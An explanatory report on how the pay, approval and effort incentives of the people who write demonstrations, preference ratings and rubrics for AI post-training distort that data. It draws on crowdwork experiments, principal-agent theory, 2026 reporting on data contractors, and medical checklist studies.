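# How the goals of demonstrators and raters distort AI training data

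## What training methods assume about the people who supply the data

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of existing text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but it doesn't yet reliably give useful answers. Developers train it to do so in a later stage called post-training, which relies heavily on material that people produce for the purpose. Some of these people write ideal answers, some choose between answers that a model has written, and some write the criteria for scoring answers. In this report, "contributors" refers to all of them.

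Contributors want decent pay for their time, and they want to pass whatever assessment keeps them on the project. They may also want colleagues to think well of them, and a few want to push the model one way or another. Any of these aims can change what a person submits, but standard training methods don't account for this. They treat each submission as evidence of what is good and train the model accordingly.

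### How a person's answer becomes a training signal

The simplest training data is the demonstration, an example of a person doing a task. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes a task that involves making a payroll spreadsheet for theatre musicians from an excerpt of their union agreement. If an expert produces the spreadsheet and a covering note, the developer then trains the model to imitate both. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and training adjusts its internal parameters to make the fragment the expert wrote more probable. The calculation is the same whether the expert thought hard about a sentence or added it as padding.

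Preference comparisons are quicker to make. A contributor reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers usually use a large stock of such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people favour. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. (A common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the main model from the pairs themselves.)

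To get from choices to scores, developers generally use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The predicted probability that a contributor picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If contributors pick A over B in 88 cases out of 100, the reward model should learn to score A about two points higher.

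These methods assume that the recorded choice follows the true probability that people prefer one answer to the other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption formally and remarks that mainstream reward models have rested on it "(unconsciously)". If the assumption fails, there is no visible error. The fitting procedure still returns scores, and the scores may still predict contributors' choices very well. But they measure whatever decided those choices, which may have been quality, length, or what contributors thought a supervisor would like.

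Scoring criteria, which the industry calls rubrics, are the newest of these materials to attract heavy spending. Dzieza (2026) reports in *The Verge* that training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, and a model can improve by trial and error against that check. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such check, so AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics for them. An expert drafts a checklist for a given prompt, a grader (a person or another model) marks an answer against each item, and the total becomes the reward. A rubric for a legal memo might give five points for citing the controlling case and two for stating the filing deadline, so a memo that cites the case but omits the deadline earns five out of seven.

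A careless rubric can spoil the score of every answer the model writes to that prompt for as long as the developer keeps training on it, whereas a careless comparison spoils only one pair. Training on rubrics also assumes that the expert listed what they would really look for, rather than what was easy to specify or likely to get past a reviewer.

### What a contributor is choosing

Economists would start somewhere else, with a person who has several possible reports to submit and picks the one with the highest total of

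pay + approval + influence − effort

Pay is the money the contributor receives for the report. Approval is the report's effect on the contributor's standing with reviewers, assessors and peers, including whether they keep the job. Influence is how far the report moves the model in a direction the contributor wants. Effort is the time and concentration the report takes. Liu and colleagues build a formal model from two of these terms, pay and effort, to study what kind of contract a company should offer.

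Being right counts in the sum only where one of the other terms depends on it. Suppose a pharmacist is comparing two long answers about a drug interaction. Checking both properly takes twenty-five minutes, while simply choosing the longer answer takes one minute. If the pay is the same and no reviewer could tell the difference, the quick choice has the higher total. If a second pharmacist is going to check the item, the quick choice may no longer come out ahead. This account is crude, and it leaves out conscience, which plenty of contributors have. Conscience can be added as another term, but the other terms may then outweigh it.

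The Bradley-Terry assumption is the special case in which the honest report happens to have the highest total. To describe the other cases, we can distinguish a contributor's *stated judgment* from their *real judgment*. Their stated judgment is the answer, rating or demonstration they submit. Their real judgment is what they would conclude if they paid proper attention and had no stake in the answer beyond getting it right.

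A contributor's real judgment can be wrong. A cardiologist who studies two answers carefully and picks the worse one has made a mistake, but the label still matches what the cardiologist thinks. Liu and colleagues do not assume that contributors mean to supply bad data, and they attribute poor labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise, among other causes. By these definitions, exhaustion makes a contributor's labels differ from their real judgment, and better incentives can help with that. Lack of expertise affects the judgment itself, so the remedy is to hire someone else.

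### A model of effort, and two kinds of error

The simplest way to put numbers on the gap comes from the same paper. Let p be the probability that a contributor who gives full attention would choose answer A over answer B. It need not be near zero or one, because competent people differ and a single person can waver. Let the effort level η (the Greek letter eta) be the share of items that the contributor judges with full attention. On the rest they flip a coin. The probability of seeing A chosen is then

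ηp + (1 − η)/2

which is the same as ½ + η(p − ½). Inattention pulls every preference toward fifty-fifty by the same factor. Suppose that careful contributors would choose A nine times in ten. At η = 0.8 the observed rate is 82 per cent, and at η = 0.5 it is 70 per cent. Put those rates through the Bradley-Terry formula and A's lead drops from 2.2 points with full attention to about 0.85 at half attention.

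This random error increases the amount of data needed, but in this simple form it does not reverse the measured preference. Whenever p is above one half, so is the observed rate, so a large enough sample of choices will still show which answer people prefer. If raters are attentive only half the time, the sample has to be roughly four times as large to give the same confidence.

Liu and colleagues cite findings of more than 20 per cent noise in many preference datasets. If every pair had a clear winner and all the noise came from coin flips, 20 per cent would imply an effort level of 0.6. Actual effort is almost certainly higher, because close calls also look like noise. In three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, the preference between the two answers was vague for most items.

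Contributors who want to save effort probably use a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, rather than flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues do not model this, but their formula covers it if the ½ is replaced with the probability that the shortcut picks A. Suppose A is longer but worse, and a careful contributor would choose it only 30 per cent of the time. Someone who attends to half the items (η = 0.5) and picks the longer answer on the rest will choose A with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 65 per cent. In this example, most choices favour the worse answer whenever η is below about 0.71, and collecting more data only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Seeking approval or influence also produces this kind of systematic error, since both goals push answers in a particular direction.

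The assumption that η is the same for all items is also somewhat doubtful. People who are short of time presumably skimp first on the long and difficult items, which are the ones a developer had most reason to hire an expert for.

Nobody can observe real judgment directly, so every estimate of the gap is indirect:

- **Known answers.** The company hides gold questions, items whose answer it already knows, among the ordinary ones. This works where an answer exists. Liu and colleagues point out that preference data typically has no true label, because two careful people may legitimately prefer different answers. Having a senior expert re-judge a sample runs into the same trouble: on a close call, disagreement with the expert says very little about effort.
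- **Repeated items.** The company shows a contributor the same pair twice, which is a self-consistency check. Careful people mostly repeat themselves, while coin-flippers do so half the time. But a person who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so the check catches random error and can miss a shortcut altogether.
- **Private re-asking.** Someone puts the question again when no pay, reviewer or audience depends on the reply. A changed answer suggests that one of those had been at work. An unchanged one is harder to read, because the contributor may not believe the promise of privacy.
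- **Later behaviour.** A lawyer who rated a model's contract review as excellent either uses it for their own clients or does not. This probably comes closest to real judgment. It is also slow to arrive, and price, habit and an employer's rules affect it too.

### Who supplies expert data in 2026

Contributors' incentives depend on who pays them and who reads their work, and in 2026 that is rarely the company that trains the model, because AI developers buy much of their expert data from intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the main ones, and says they recruit professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees who work a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) adds doctors and social workers.

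Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), citing The Information, reported that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, that about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build AI models, and that roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors.

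An expert's work passes through other people before it reaches the model. Dzieza, who interviewed more than thirty workers, found that some wrote rubrics, some graded those rubrics, some scored chatbot answers against them, and some wrote the ideal answer. Others wrote "reasoning traces", which set out every step toward the ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Business Insider describes an OpenAI project, run by the data company Handshake AI, in which about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers invent personas based on their own occupations and write realistic assignments for them. Handshake reviews the material twice, once with an industry expert, and OpenAI reviews it a third time.

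*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes rating work done by hundreds of OpenAI contractors. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then use an instruction guide to rate and critique a set of ChatGPT replies. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that other OpenAI projects can have more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom only review the others.

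Most of the workers know little about who will use their data. Managers refer to the customer as "the client", Dzieza writes, and a worker who discovers the name is not allowed to tell even colleagues. A contributor who hopes to stay on the project therefore has good reason to write for the next reviewer, whose approval counts and who is often another contractor with a separate guide. Developers also learn little about individual workers. A developer buys a batch, pauses the project to see how the data affects its model, and comes back with changed requirements. Because the developer pools each contributor's work with everyone else's, and often with AI-generated data, Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to assess one person reliably from the finished model's performance.

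Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) collected 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms, and the median on 5 December 2026 was $50 an hour. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing for people with a degree and two or three years' experience, offers $50 to $60, after a short interview with an AI and a paid assessment. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found the same kind of work in law, medicine and finance paying $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

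Advertised rates overstate earnings. Mercor's $4 million a day comes to about $133 for each contractor, which is less than three hours' work at $50. Outlier mostly doesn't pay contributors for training and meetings, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Some contractors on Handshake's OpenAI projects told Business Insider that the company had accused them of breaking its rules and withheld up to several thousand dollars each. One of them received an email ruling out any appeal.

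Pay rates also change during a project. Mercor closed a project that paid $21 an hour for tagging Instagram videos and invited its several thousand workers to do the identical job at $16. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that tasks got harder, the time allowed for each got shorter and pay fell. One contributor's target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Although the contracts are hourly, a worker who can lose the job by exceeding a target is in much the same position as one paid by the task.

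## Payment per item, saved effort and work handed to AI

Under a piece rate, a contributor earns a fixed sum for each item and chooses how long to spend on it. Suppose the rate is $2 for comparing two chatbot answers. A contributor who spends six minutes on each pair completes ten an hour and earns $20. One who spends two minutes completes thirty and earns $60, so reading the answers properly means earning $40 an hour less.

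The threat of rejection closes only part of this gap. If the company refuses to pay for 30 per cent of the hurried items and 5 per cent of the careful ones, the hurried contributor still earns $42 an hour and the careful one $19. To make their earnings equal, the company would have to reject about two-thirds of the hurried work. It can't easily do that with preference comparisons. Someone flipping a coin would choose the better answer half the time, so even a reviewer who knew the better answer in every pair would reject only half of their choices. The coin-flipper would earn $30 an hour, and a contributor whose shortcut beats chance would earn more.

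Rejection discourages hasty work more when it costs the contributor more than the fee for one item. Suppose each rejection also reduces the contributor's future earnings by $3, through a lower rating or a greater risk of losing the account. The hurried contributor, with nine rejections an hour, now nets $15 an hour, and the careful one $17.50. Whether a piece rate leads to hasty work therefore depends a good deal on what contributors think will happen if someone notices.

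Payment per item remains common. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) describes a flat rate as the default on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs where most of the experiments below took place. Companies that supply data to AI developers also pay this way. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, writes that crowdwork platforms pay contractors per task, and only if the client approves the result. Scale AI, the parent company of Outlier, confirmed to Silva's organisation that it pays contributors to its Remotasks platform this way.

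Outlier uses a hybrid pay system. According to AlgorithmWatch, each task has a time limit, and a contributor who exceeds it can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. Some projects have a second deadline, after which the contributor gets nothing. One American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document and still could not find the last error the system had flagged as the deadline for any pay approached. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* recommends time limits to make earnings more even and predictable, which may well be right for simple image labels. But under Outlier's terms, contributors who take the time to check one more source are the most likely to lose money.

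### Why paying for volume reduces care

A buyer who wants careful judgment often pays for volume because volume is easy to count. Economists study this problem with principal-agent models, in which an employer pays a worker whose effort it cannot see directly. In the simplest versions, the worker has one task, so stronger incentives produce more of what the employer wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the worker several tasks, or one task with several aspects, and reached a different conclusion.

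Here is a two-part version. A contributor puts effort t₁ into volume and t₂ into care. The employer sees an imperfect measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is fixed pay and the two α's say how much an extra unit of each measure earns. The effort costs the contributor C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total. An extra minute is equally tiring whether it goes into volume or care, so a contributor who wants money puts it wherever α is larger. If the employer has no usable measure of care, α₂ is zero, and any positive payment for volume draws effort away from care.

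When care matters enough, the best contract in this model can be a fixed wage with no reward for volume. This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for flat pay and that hasty work is worth little to the employer. The second assumption is plausible for expert judgments but less so for tasks like drawing boxes around cars.

An employer could also try to measure care and pay for it, but if the measure is noisy, the contributor's income depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom deduct the cost of that risk from the value of the contract. For a single measure, the deduction is ½rα²σ², where r is the worker's aversion to risk, α is how strongly pay depends on the measure, and σ² is the variance of the measure's error. Agreement with a senior reviewer on close calls is a very noisy measure. Paying a lot for agreement would therefore make a careful contributor's income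 erratic, while paying a little would leave the piece rate as the stronger incentive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and pay the two differently. A data company could ask one group to check whether the citations in a legal memo exist, at a rate per correct citation, and ask another which memo a client would rather receive. When performance is hard to measure, employers can also restrict what else workers do during work time, but this is difficult when people work at home. They therefore predict that employers will rely more on performance pay for home workers, and remote data work seems to fit. AlgorithmWatch describes monitoring software that times Outlier's workers, which looks like an attempt to restrict what they do as well.

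### One task under three pay schemes

The theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues measured the effect by paying people in different ways for the same job. Workers searched graphs of a star's brightness for the slight dips that occur when a planet passes in front of the star. Astronomers had added simulated dips to some of the real graphs, so the experimenters knew where those dips were.

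The experimenters randomly assigned 356 Mechanical Turk workers to be paid per graph, per dip marked, or per minute. No worker's pay depended on accuracy. After a pilot, the experimenters adjusted the rates so that all three groups would earn roughly $5 an hour. In the results, precision is the share of marks that fell on a real dip, and recall is the share of real dips that workers marked.

| Pay scheme | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
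|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0331 per graph | 21.4 | 1.38 | 0.660 | 0.454 |
| $0.0197 per mark | 28.0 | 1.90 | 0.635 | 0.485 |
| $0.08 per minute | 34.7 | 1.35 | 0.713 | 0.497 |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62 per cent longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph, and did better on both measures of accuracy. Workers paid for marks made more marks, and more of those marks were wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict these distortions.

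They are also fairly small. In theory, workers paid per graph should have clicked through as fast as the software allowed, once every five seconds, but hardly anyone seems to have done so. Many workers said they had stopped early because they doubted the quality of their work. Some feared their work would be rejected, and others didn't want to submit bad data.

The rates and speeds in the table imply that each graph cost about 4.6 cents when workers were paid per minute and 3.3 cents when they were paid per graph. The per-minute workers were also inactive for 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the per-graph workers. A buyer might reasonably prefer four hurried readings to three careful ones if the errors were random, but the per-graph workers fell furthest behind on the hardest graphs, where their recall was clearly the worst of any group, so extra hurried readings will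 tend to miss the same difficult cases. This supports the previous section's suggestion that people short of time skimp first on difficult items, at least for spotting planets.

### What saving effort looks like

Since 1991, survey researchers have called this behaviour satisficing, meaning that a person settles for an answer that is good enough. Answering a question well takes four steps: understanding it, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment and matching that judgment to one of the options. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps less thoroughly and take the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, they skip the recall and the judgment and look for an answer that will merely seem reasonable. They might agree with any statement in the question, endorse the status quo, give every item in a list the same rating, or say they don't know.

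All of these have plausible counterparts in data work. A contributor who has to score an answer for accuracy, tone and completeness can give it a four on each. A grader using a rubric can tick "yes" for every item the answer appears to mention. A contractor who has trained models for several companies told Cox that they sometimes choose answers at random and sometimes deliberately pick the worst one.

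The effort level η describes strong satisficing quite well, because in that model a contributor either judges an item properly or doesn't judge it. Weak satisficing is harder to represent and probably harder to catch. The contributor reads both answers and can give a sensible reason for preferring one, but hasn't checked details such as a dosage or a cited case. Such judgments systematically favour whichever answer looks better on a quick reading, so they reward a model for polish.

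People try to save effort even without a piece rate. Many survey respondents get the same reward however long they take, and they still tire as a questionnaire goes on. A piece rate adds a financial incentive to save effort, so removing it should reduce satisficing but not end it.

### Whether more money buys better work

Raising the rate may not stop contributors from cutting corners. Mason and Watts tested the effect of pay on Mechanical Turk in 2009 by varying the fee between one and ten cents a task. People completed more tasks when the fee was higher, but their work was no better. In a second experiment, with a different task, people did more when they were paid than when they weren't, but the size of the fee affected neither the quantity nor the quality of their work.

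Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring. People who received more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than anyone else. The form of payment did make a difference, as workers paid only after finishing a whole batch put in more effort than workers paid per item. Mao and colleagues, reviewing this literature, report that Rogstadius and colleagues made a similar observation about pay and quality in 2011.

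They also describe a 2013 experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun in which the size of a performance bonus made no difference by itself, but raising it partway through a session improved the work and cutting it made the work worse. Perhaps people judge pay mainly against what they were recently paid. If that carries over to AI data work, a company that lowers its rates in the middle of a project may get worse data than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

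In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base fee of 50 cents each to find them. Some workers could earn an extra dollar by finding 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus.

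But an unconditional dollar had the same effect, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues explained this with another part of the experiment, which guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those given the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. People had evidently been working harder than they needed to because they feared rejection. Workers whose work is rejected on Mechanical Turk lose the fee and part of their approval rating, so a larger fee gave them more to lose. In most of the earlier experiments, the task was easy or extra instructions had shown workers what would be acceptable, so they had less reason to fear rejection and a higher fee made less difference.

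Ho and colleagues put this into a formula. A worker chooses the quality level q that maximises

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base fee, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of producing work of quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's guesses about how likely work of that quality is to earn each payment. A buyer can improve quality by changing those guesses, without changing the fee. If the buyer told workers nothing about the standard, anxious workers would be careful while confident ones rushed.

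The conditional bonus was still cheaper, at 97 cents per worker against $1.50 when everyone received the extra dollar. In follow-up experiments, Ho and colleagues reported that a five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and that workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each further dollar of bonus. The exact target mattered less than the size of the bonus. Workers found more mistakes when the target was 25 or 75 per cent of them, but a target of 100 per cent produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

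They then tried bonuses on other tasks. Bonuses helped people spot differences between pairs of images but did not clearly help them transcribe handwriting, where average accuracy without a bonus was already 95 per cent. Nor did bonuses help people transcribe recordings of heavily accented speech, even though accuracy there was only 75 per cent. Workers who took longer did better in the proofreading and image tasks, but not in the transcription tasks. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work where extra effort improves the result. They suggest that a buyer run a small pilot at fixed pay and plot time against quality before offering bonuses. The plot is only a guide, since slow workers may differ from fast ones in other ways.

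These tasks took minutes and paid cents, whereas a doctor who writes rubrics has more at stake and more professional pride. Still, the distinction seems useful for AI data. Extra time helps a contributor check whether a cited case exists or a spreadsheet adds up. It probably helps less with choosing between two accurate, well-written letters of condolence. A bonus also requires some measure of quality, which gold questions can provide only where there is a known answer.

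### When the shortcut is a chatbot

In the examples so far, hurried work has also been worse, and a reviewer has had some chance of noticing. With a chatbot, contributors can rush written tasks without necessarily doing them worse, and reviewers are less likely to notice. If short written answers paid the $2 rate from the start of this section, a contributor who submitted AI-written work after two minutes would earn $57 an hour, compared with $19 for a careful colleague, provided reviewers rejected the AI-written work no more often than the colleague's.

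Contributors began handing work to AI within months of ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for an earlier study, before such tools existed. Of 46 new summaries, the classifier labelled 21 as synthetic when the threshold was a probability above 50 per cent, and 15 when it was about 98 per cent, which gave rise to the often repeated range of 33 to 46 per cent.

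The margin of error is wide because there were so few summaries, but the workers' keystroke records supported the classifier, which labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The task was also close to a worst case, because it was tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

A larger follow-up used Prolific, a platform designed for research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave 168 people the same kind of task in July 2023, without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-generated. They then tested ways to prevent AI use on 720 more people. They asked some participants directly not to use AI, asked others only to write in their own words, and made no request of the rest. They also made it harder for some to use a chatbot, by showing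 the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

With no request and no obstacle, the estimate was 27.6 per cent. A direct request alone lowered it to 24 per cent, and a direct request with either obstacle lowered it to about 16 per cent. The vaguer wording had no reliable effect. Asking people afterwards did not help much either. Of the 31 participants who had revealed their AI use, for instance by pasting in text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

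All of these figures are now dated. Veselovsky and colleagues noted at the time that AI tools were becoming able to read images and work without copying and pasting. Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut AI use by nearly half in 2023, but would therefore probably achieve much less today. The incentive to use AI has also grown as its output has improved.

### The dismissals of 2026

Reports from September 2026 suggest that some of the people who train OpenAI's models also use AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Two of the contractors said that data companies had dismissed people for using AI. One of them said it happened "all the time" and that using AI was the quickest way to lose the job. Another contractor admitted to having used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity"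 of their work. This contractor had not enjoyed the work and had wanted "a little boost".

Other contractors are responsible for catching people who use AI, and one document instructs them, "Do not use AI detection tools, or AI yourself." It names GPTZero, a popular detector, and describes such tools as unreliable. The ban on AI also covers grammar checkers and translation software. Reviewers are supposed to judge the overall pattern, looking for repetitive words, characteristic punctuation such as frequent dashes, and suspiciously quick work. They must not tell a contributor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Many contractors post examples in the chat channels they use for advice and ask whether the text is AI-generated.

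Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

These accounts show that some workers use AI and that companies punish it, but not how common it is, since a contractor sees only some colleagues and a company sees only the people it catches. The distrust of detectors has some basis. When Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tried GPTZero on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, it identified six. Their own classifier did far better, but they had trained it for one task and had a stock of answers to that task that they knew people had written. A developer who commissions new kinds of work every month rarely has such a stock.

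Human reviewers will make mistakes too. Suppose that one submission in ten is AI-written, and that reviewers flag 70 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, they would flag 70 that are AI-written and 45 that aren't, so nearly four in ten flagged submissions would be honest. An expert who works fast or likes dashes therefore has some reason to slow down and write less naturally. Someone who does use AI can rewrite its output a little and wait before submitting it, and will be paid for the wait if the pay is hourly.

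The discussion so far concerns written work, but a preference comparison may consist of a single choice, which has no style to analyse. A contributor who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice leaves almost no evidence for a reviewer to find. Requiring a written explanation gives the reviewer some text to read, but the contributor can have the chatbot write that too.

### Rented accounts

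A company has to know who a contributor is to punish them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on data platforms, especially Outlier, that makes this harder. Platforms set pay according to what is customary in each country, so a European or American account is worth much more than a Kenyan or Indian one. People in low-wage countries buy or rent the higher-paid accounts and connect through a residential proxy, a service that makes their internet traffic appear to come from a household in the account's country.

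The reporters posed as a Spaniard and met a trader who wanted to open an account with their phone number and identity document. The trader claimed to obtain ten accounts a day this way. Another seller took $70 for an account and $30 for extra software, then demanded another $50 without delivering anything. The reporters also posed as a Romanian account owner offering 40 per cent of the earnings, and six people in Kenya said they were willing to do the work. One said a Canadian owner was already giving him half. Another, who managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

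Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's direct questions, but said in a statement that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. A worker in Germany said Outlier had become stricter. Most of the traders' claims are impossible to verify, and people who sell fake accounts have an incentive to exaggerate.

Some of these hidden workers may be very good. The man with the Canadian arrangement said that high-quality work was the way to avoid suspension, and he offered to do mathematics, chemistry and biology. If a question has a checkable answer, it may not matter to the developer that he lives in Kenya. It does matter if the developer wanted to know how a Canadian would react to a joke, or was paying for a lawyer licensed in Ontario. Several people may also share one account, in which case the company's record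 of how accurate or consistent the account has been doesn't describe any one of them.

Account trading also weakens the main deterrent against careless work. In the calculation that opened this section, careful work paid better once each rejection reduced future earnings by about $3. Someone who can move to another account for $70 has less to lose from rejections.

### Whether AI help makes the data worse

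There is a serious case for accepting crowd workers' use of AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West cite early studies in which language models labelled text more accurately than crowd workers, and one in which a model outperformed experts. In the follow-up on Prolific, the summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic kept 40 per cent of the keywords carrying essential information, while those it labelled human kept 31 per cent. Asking people directly not to use AI also had a drawback, since among the summaries labelled human, theirs kept fewer of the keywords. Models have improved enormously since 2023, so the case is now stronger for questions with a right answer.

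If the developer only wants accuracy, however, it has little reason to hire a contributor to operate the chatbot. As Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West point out, it could ask the model directly and probably pay less. It pays professionals for something the model doesn't already have. When a tax lawyer pastes the question into a chatbot and submits the reply, the developer pays a lawyer's rate for material it could have generated itself, and then treats it as independent evidence of how well the model is doing.

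Handing work to AI also reduces variety. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much summaries resembled one another, and scored the synthetic ones at 46 per cent and the human ones at 27 per cent. This may not matter much for summaries of medical abstracts, but it does for preference data, because a reward model learns from how people's choices divide. Suppose that 70 per cent of careful contributors would prefer answer A, and that 30 per cent of all contributors hand the decision to the same chatbot, which always picks B. The share choosing A falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, so a clear preference becomes nearly a tie. If those contributors had flipped coins instead, A would still have won with 64 per cent. Hiring more people doesn't help if the same share of them use the chatbot.

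Some AI assistance can help contributors give their own judgment. A tired pharmacist who uses AI to look up an interaction, reads the source, and then decides which answer is better has probably moved closer to their real judgment. If the pharmacist instead asks the AI which answer is better and copies the reply, the judgment submitted isn't theirs. A blanket ban treats both uses alike and gives people a reason to hide either one. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that strict measures could make people more reluctant to admit to using AI. A developer that allowed lookups and asked contributors to record them would at least know which labels involved a recorded lookup, although some contributors would still conceal other uses.

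## Trainees and contractors who work for the assessor

Some contributors want to save effort and do less work than the developer is paying for. Those who want to pass an assessment may work very hard, but on the things an assessor will notice.

Suppose a paediatrician is writing an example reply to a parent whose child has a fever, and a reviewer will score it. In her clinic, she would ask two questions and then usually tell the parent to wait a day. For the reviewer, she adds a list of rare causes, because she can't get credit for causes she ruled out without mentioning them. She leaves out the advice to wait in case the reviewer thinks it's unsafe. She also writes a sympathetic opening because she has noticed that reviewers on this project like one.

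She may benefit from taking out the advice even if she is certain it's right. If a pass is worth $40, and the reviewer would pass the cautious reply 95% of the time and the shorter one 75% of the time, the shorter reply costs her $8 on average. The developer, who hired her for her clinical judgment, gets an answer that a student could have written.

### What a checklist rewards

Medical schools have studied this problem for decades, because they often examine students by having them interview actors who play patients. An examiner ticks off what the student asks. Hodges and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, gave this kind of exam to 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) and 14 experienced family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews. An examiner scored every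 interview on a yes/no checklist and gave a global rating, an overall judgment of the candidate's performance.

The experienced physicians got significantly better global ratings than the students and residents, but significantly worse checklist scores. The usual explanation is that a checklist gives a point for each item covered, and an experienced doctor reaches a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions while a student works through everything.

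The study was small, and it doesn't prove that the physicians were better doctors. Participants gave one diagnosis after two minutes and another at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the evidence of greater skill is the examiners' overall impression. The experiment also doesn't show anyone changing their behaviour for a grade, because the physicians had qualified long before and had little reason to seek high marks. But it does show why someone might, since a physician whose job depended on the checklist would benefit from asking the questions a student asks.

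Later studies have often found that checklist scores do rise with training. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, a checklist and a global rating could both distinguish levels of expertise. The study suggests the checklist may have worked because it graded each item on a five-point scale, whereas most checklists use yes or no.

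The rubrics that AI developers buy often resemble yes/no checklists. If a legal rubric gives two points for stating the filing deadline, a lawyer writing the ideal answer has a reason to state it even when the client already knows it. Scoring the answer from one to five on how well it uses the controlling case would capture more of the lawyer's skill, but it would take longer and require a grader able to judge legal reasoning.

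*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) compared vague standards, incomplete rules and full rules among 307 people, half of whom also had a financial incentive. It found that clear rules and higher pay increased the percentage of correct answers. But when a task has no clearly correct answer, contributors may just learn from a detailed rule more precisely what will earn a mark.

### Behaviour in and out of sight

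Hospitals offer good evidence on how people behave when an assessor is present, because they send auditors to check whether staff clean their hands. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system to record every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months. The system also tracked where the auditors were. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that someone is watching.)

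Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of sight at the same time. The visible dispensers had averaged 1.07 uses an hour in the previous week and 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditor arrived, so it's unlikely that auditors had picked busy places. Dispenser use inside patient rooms did not change significantly.

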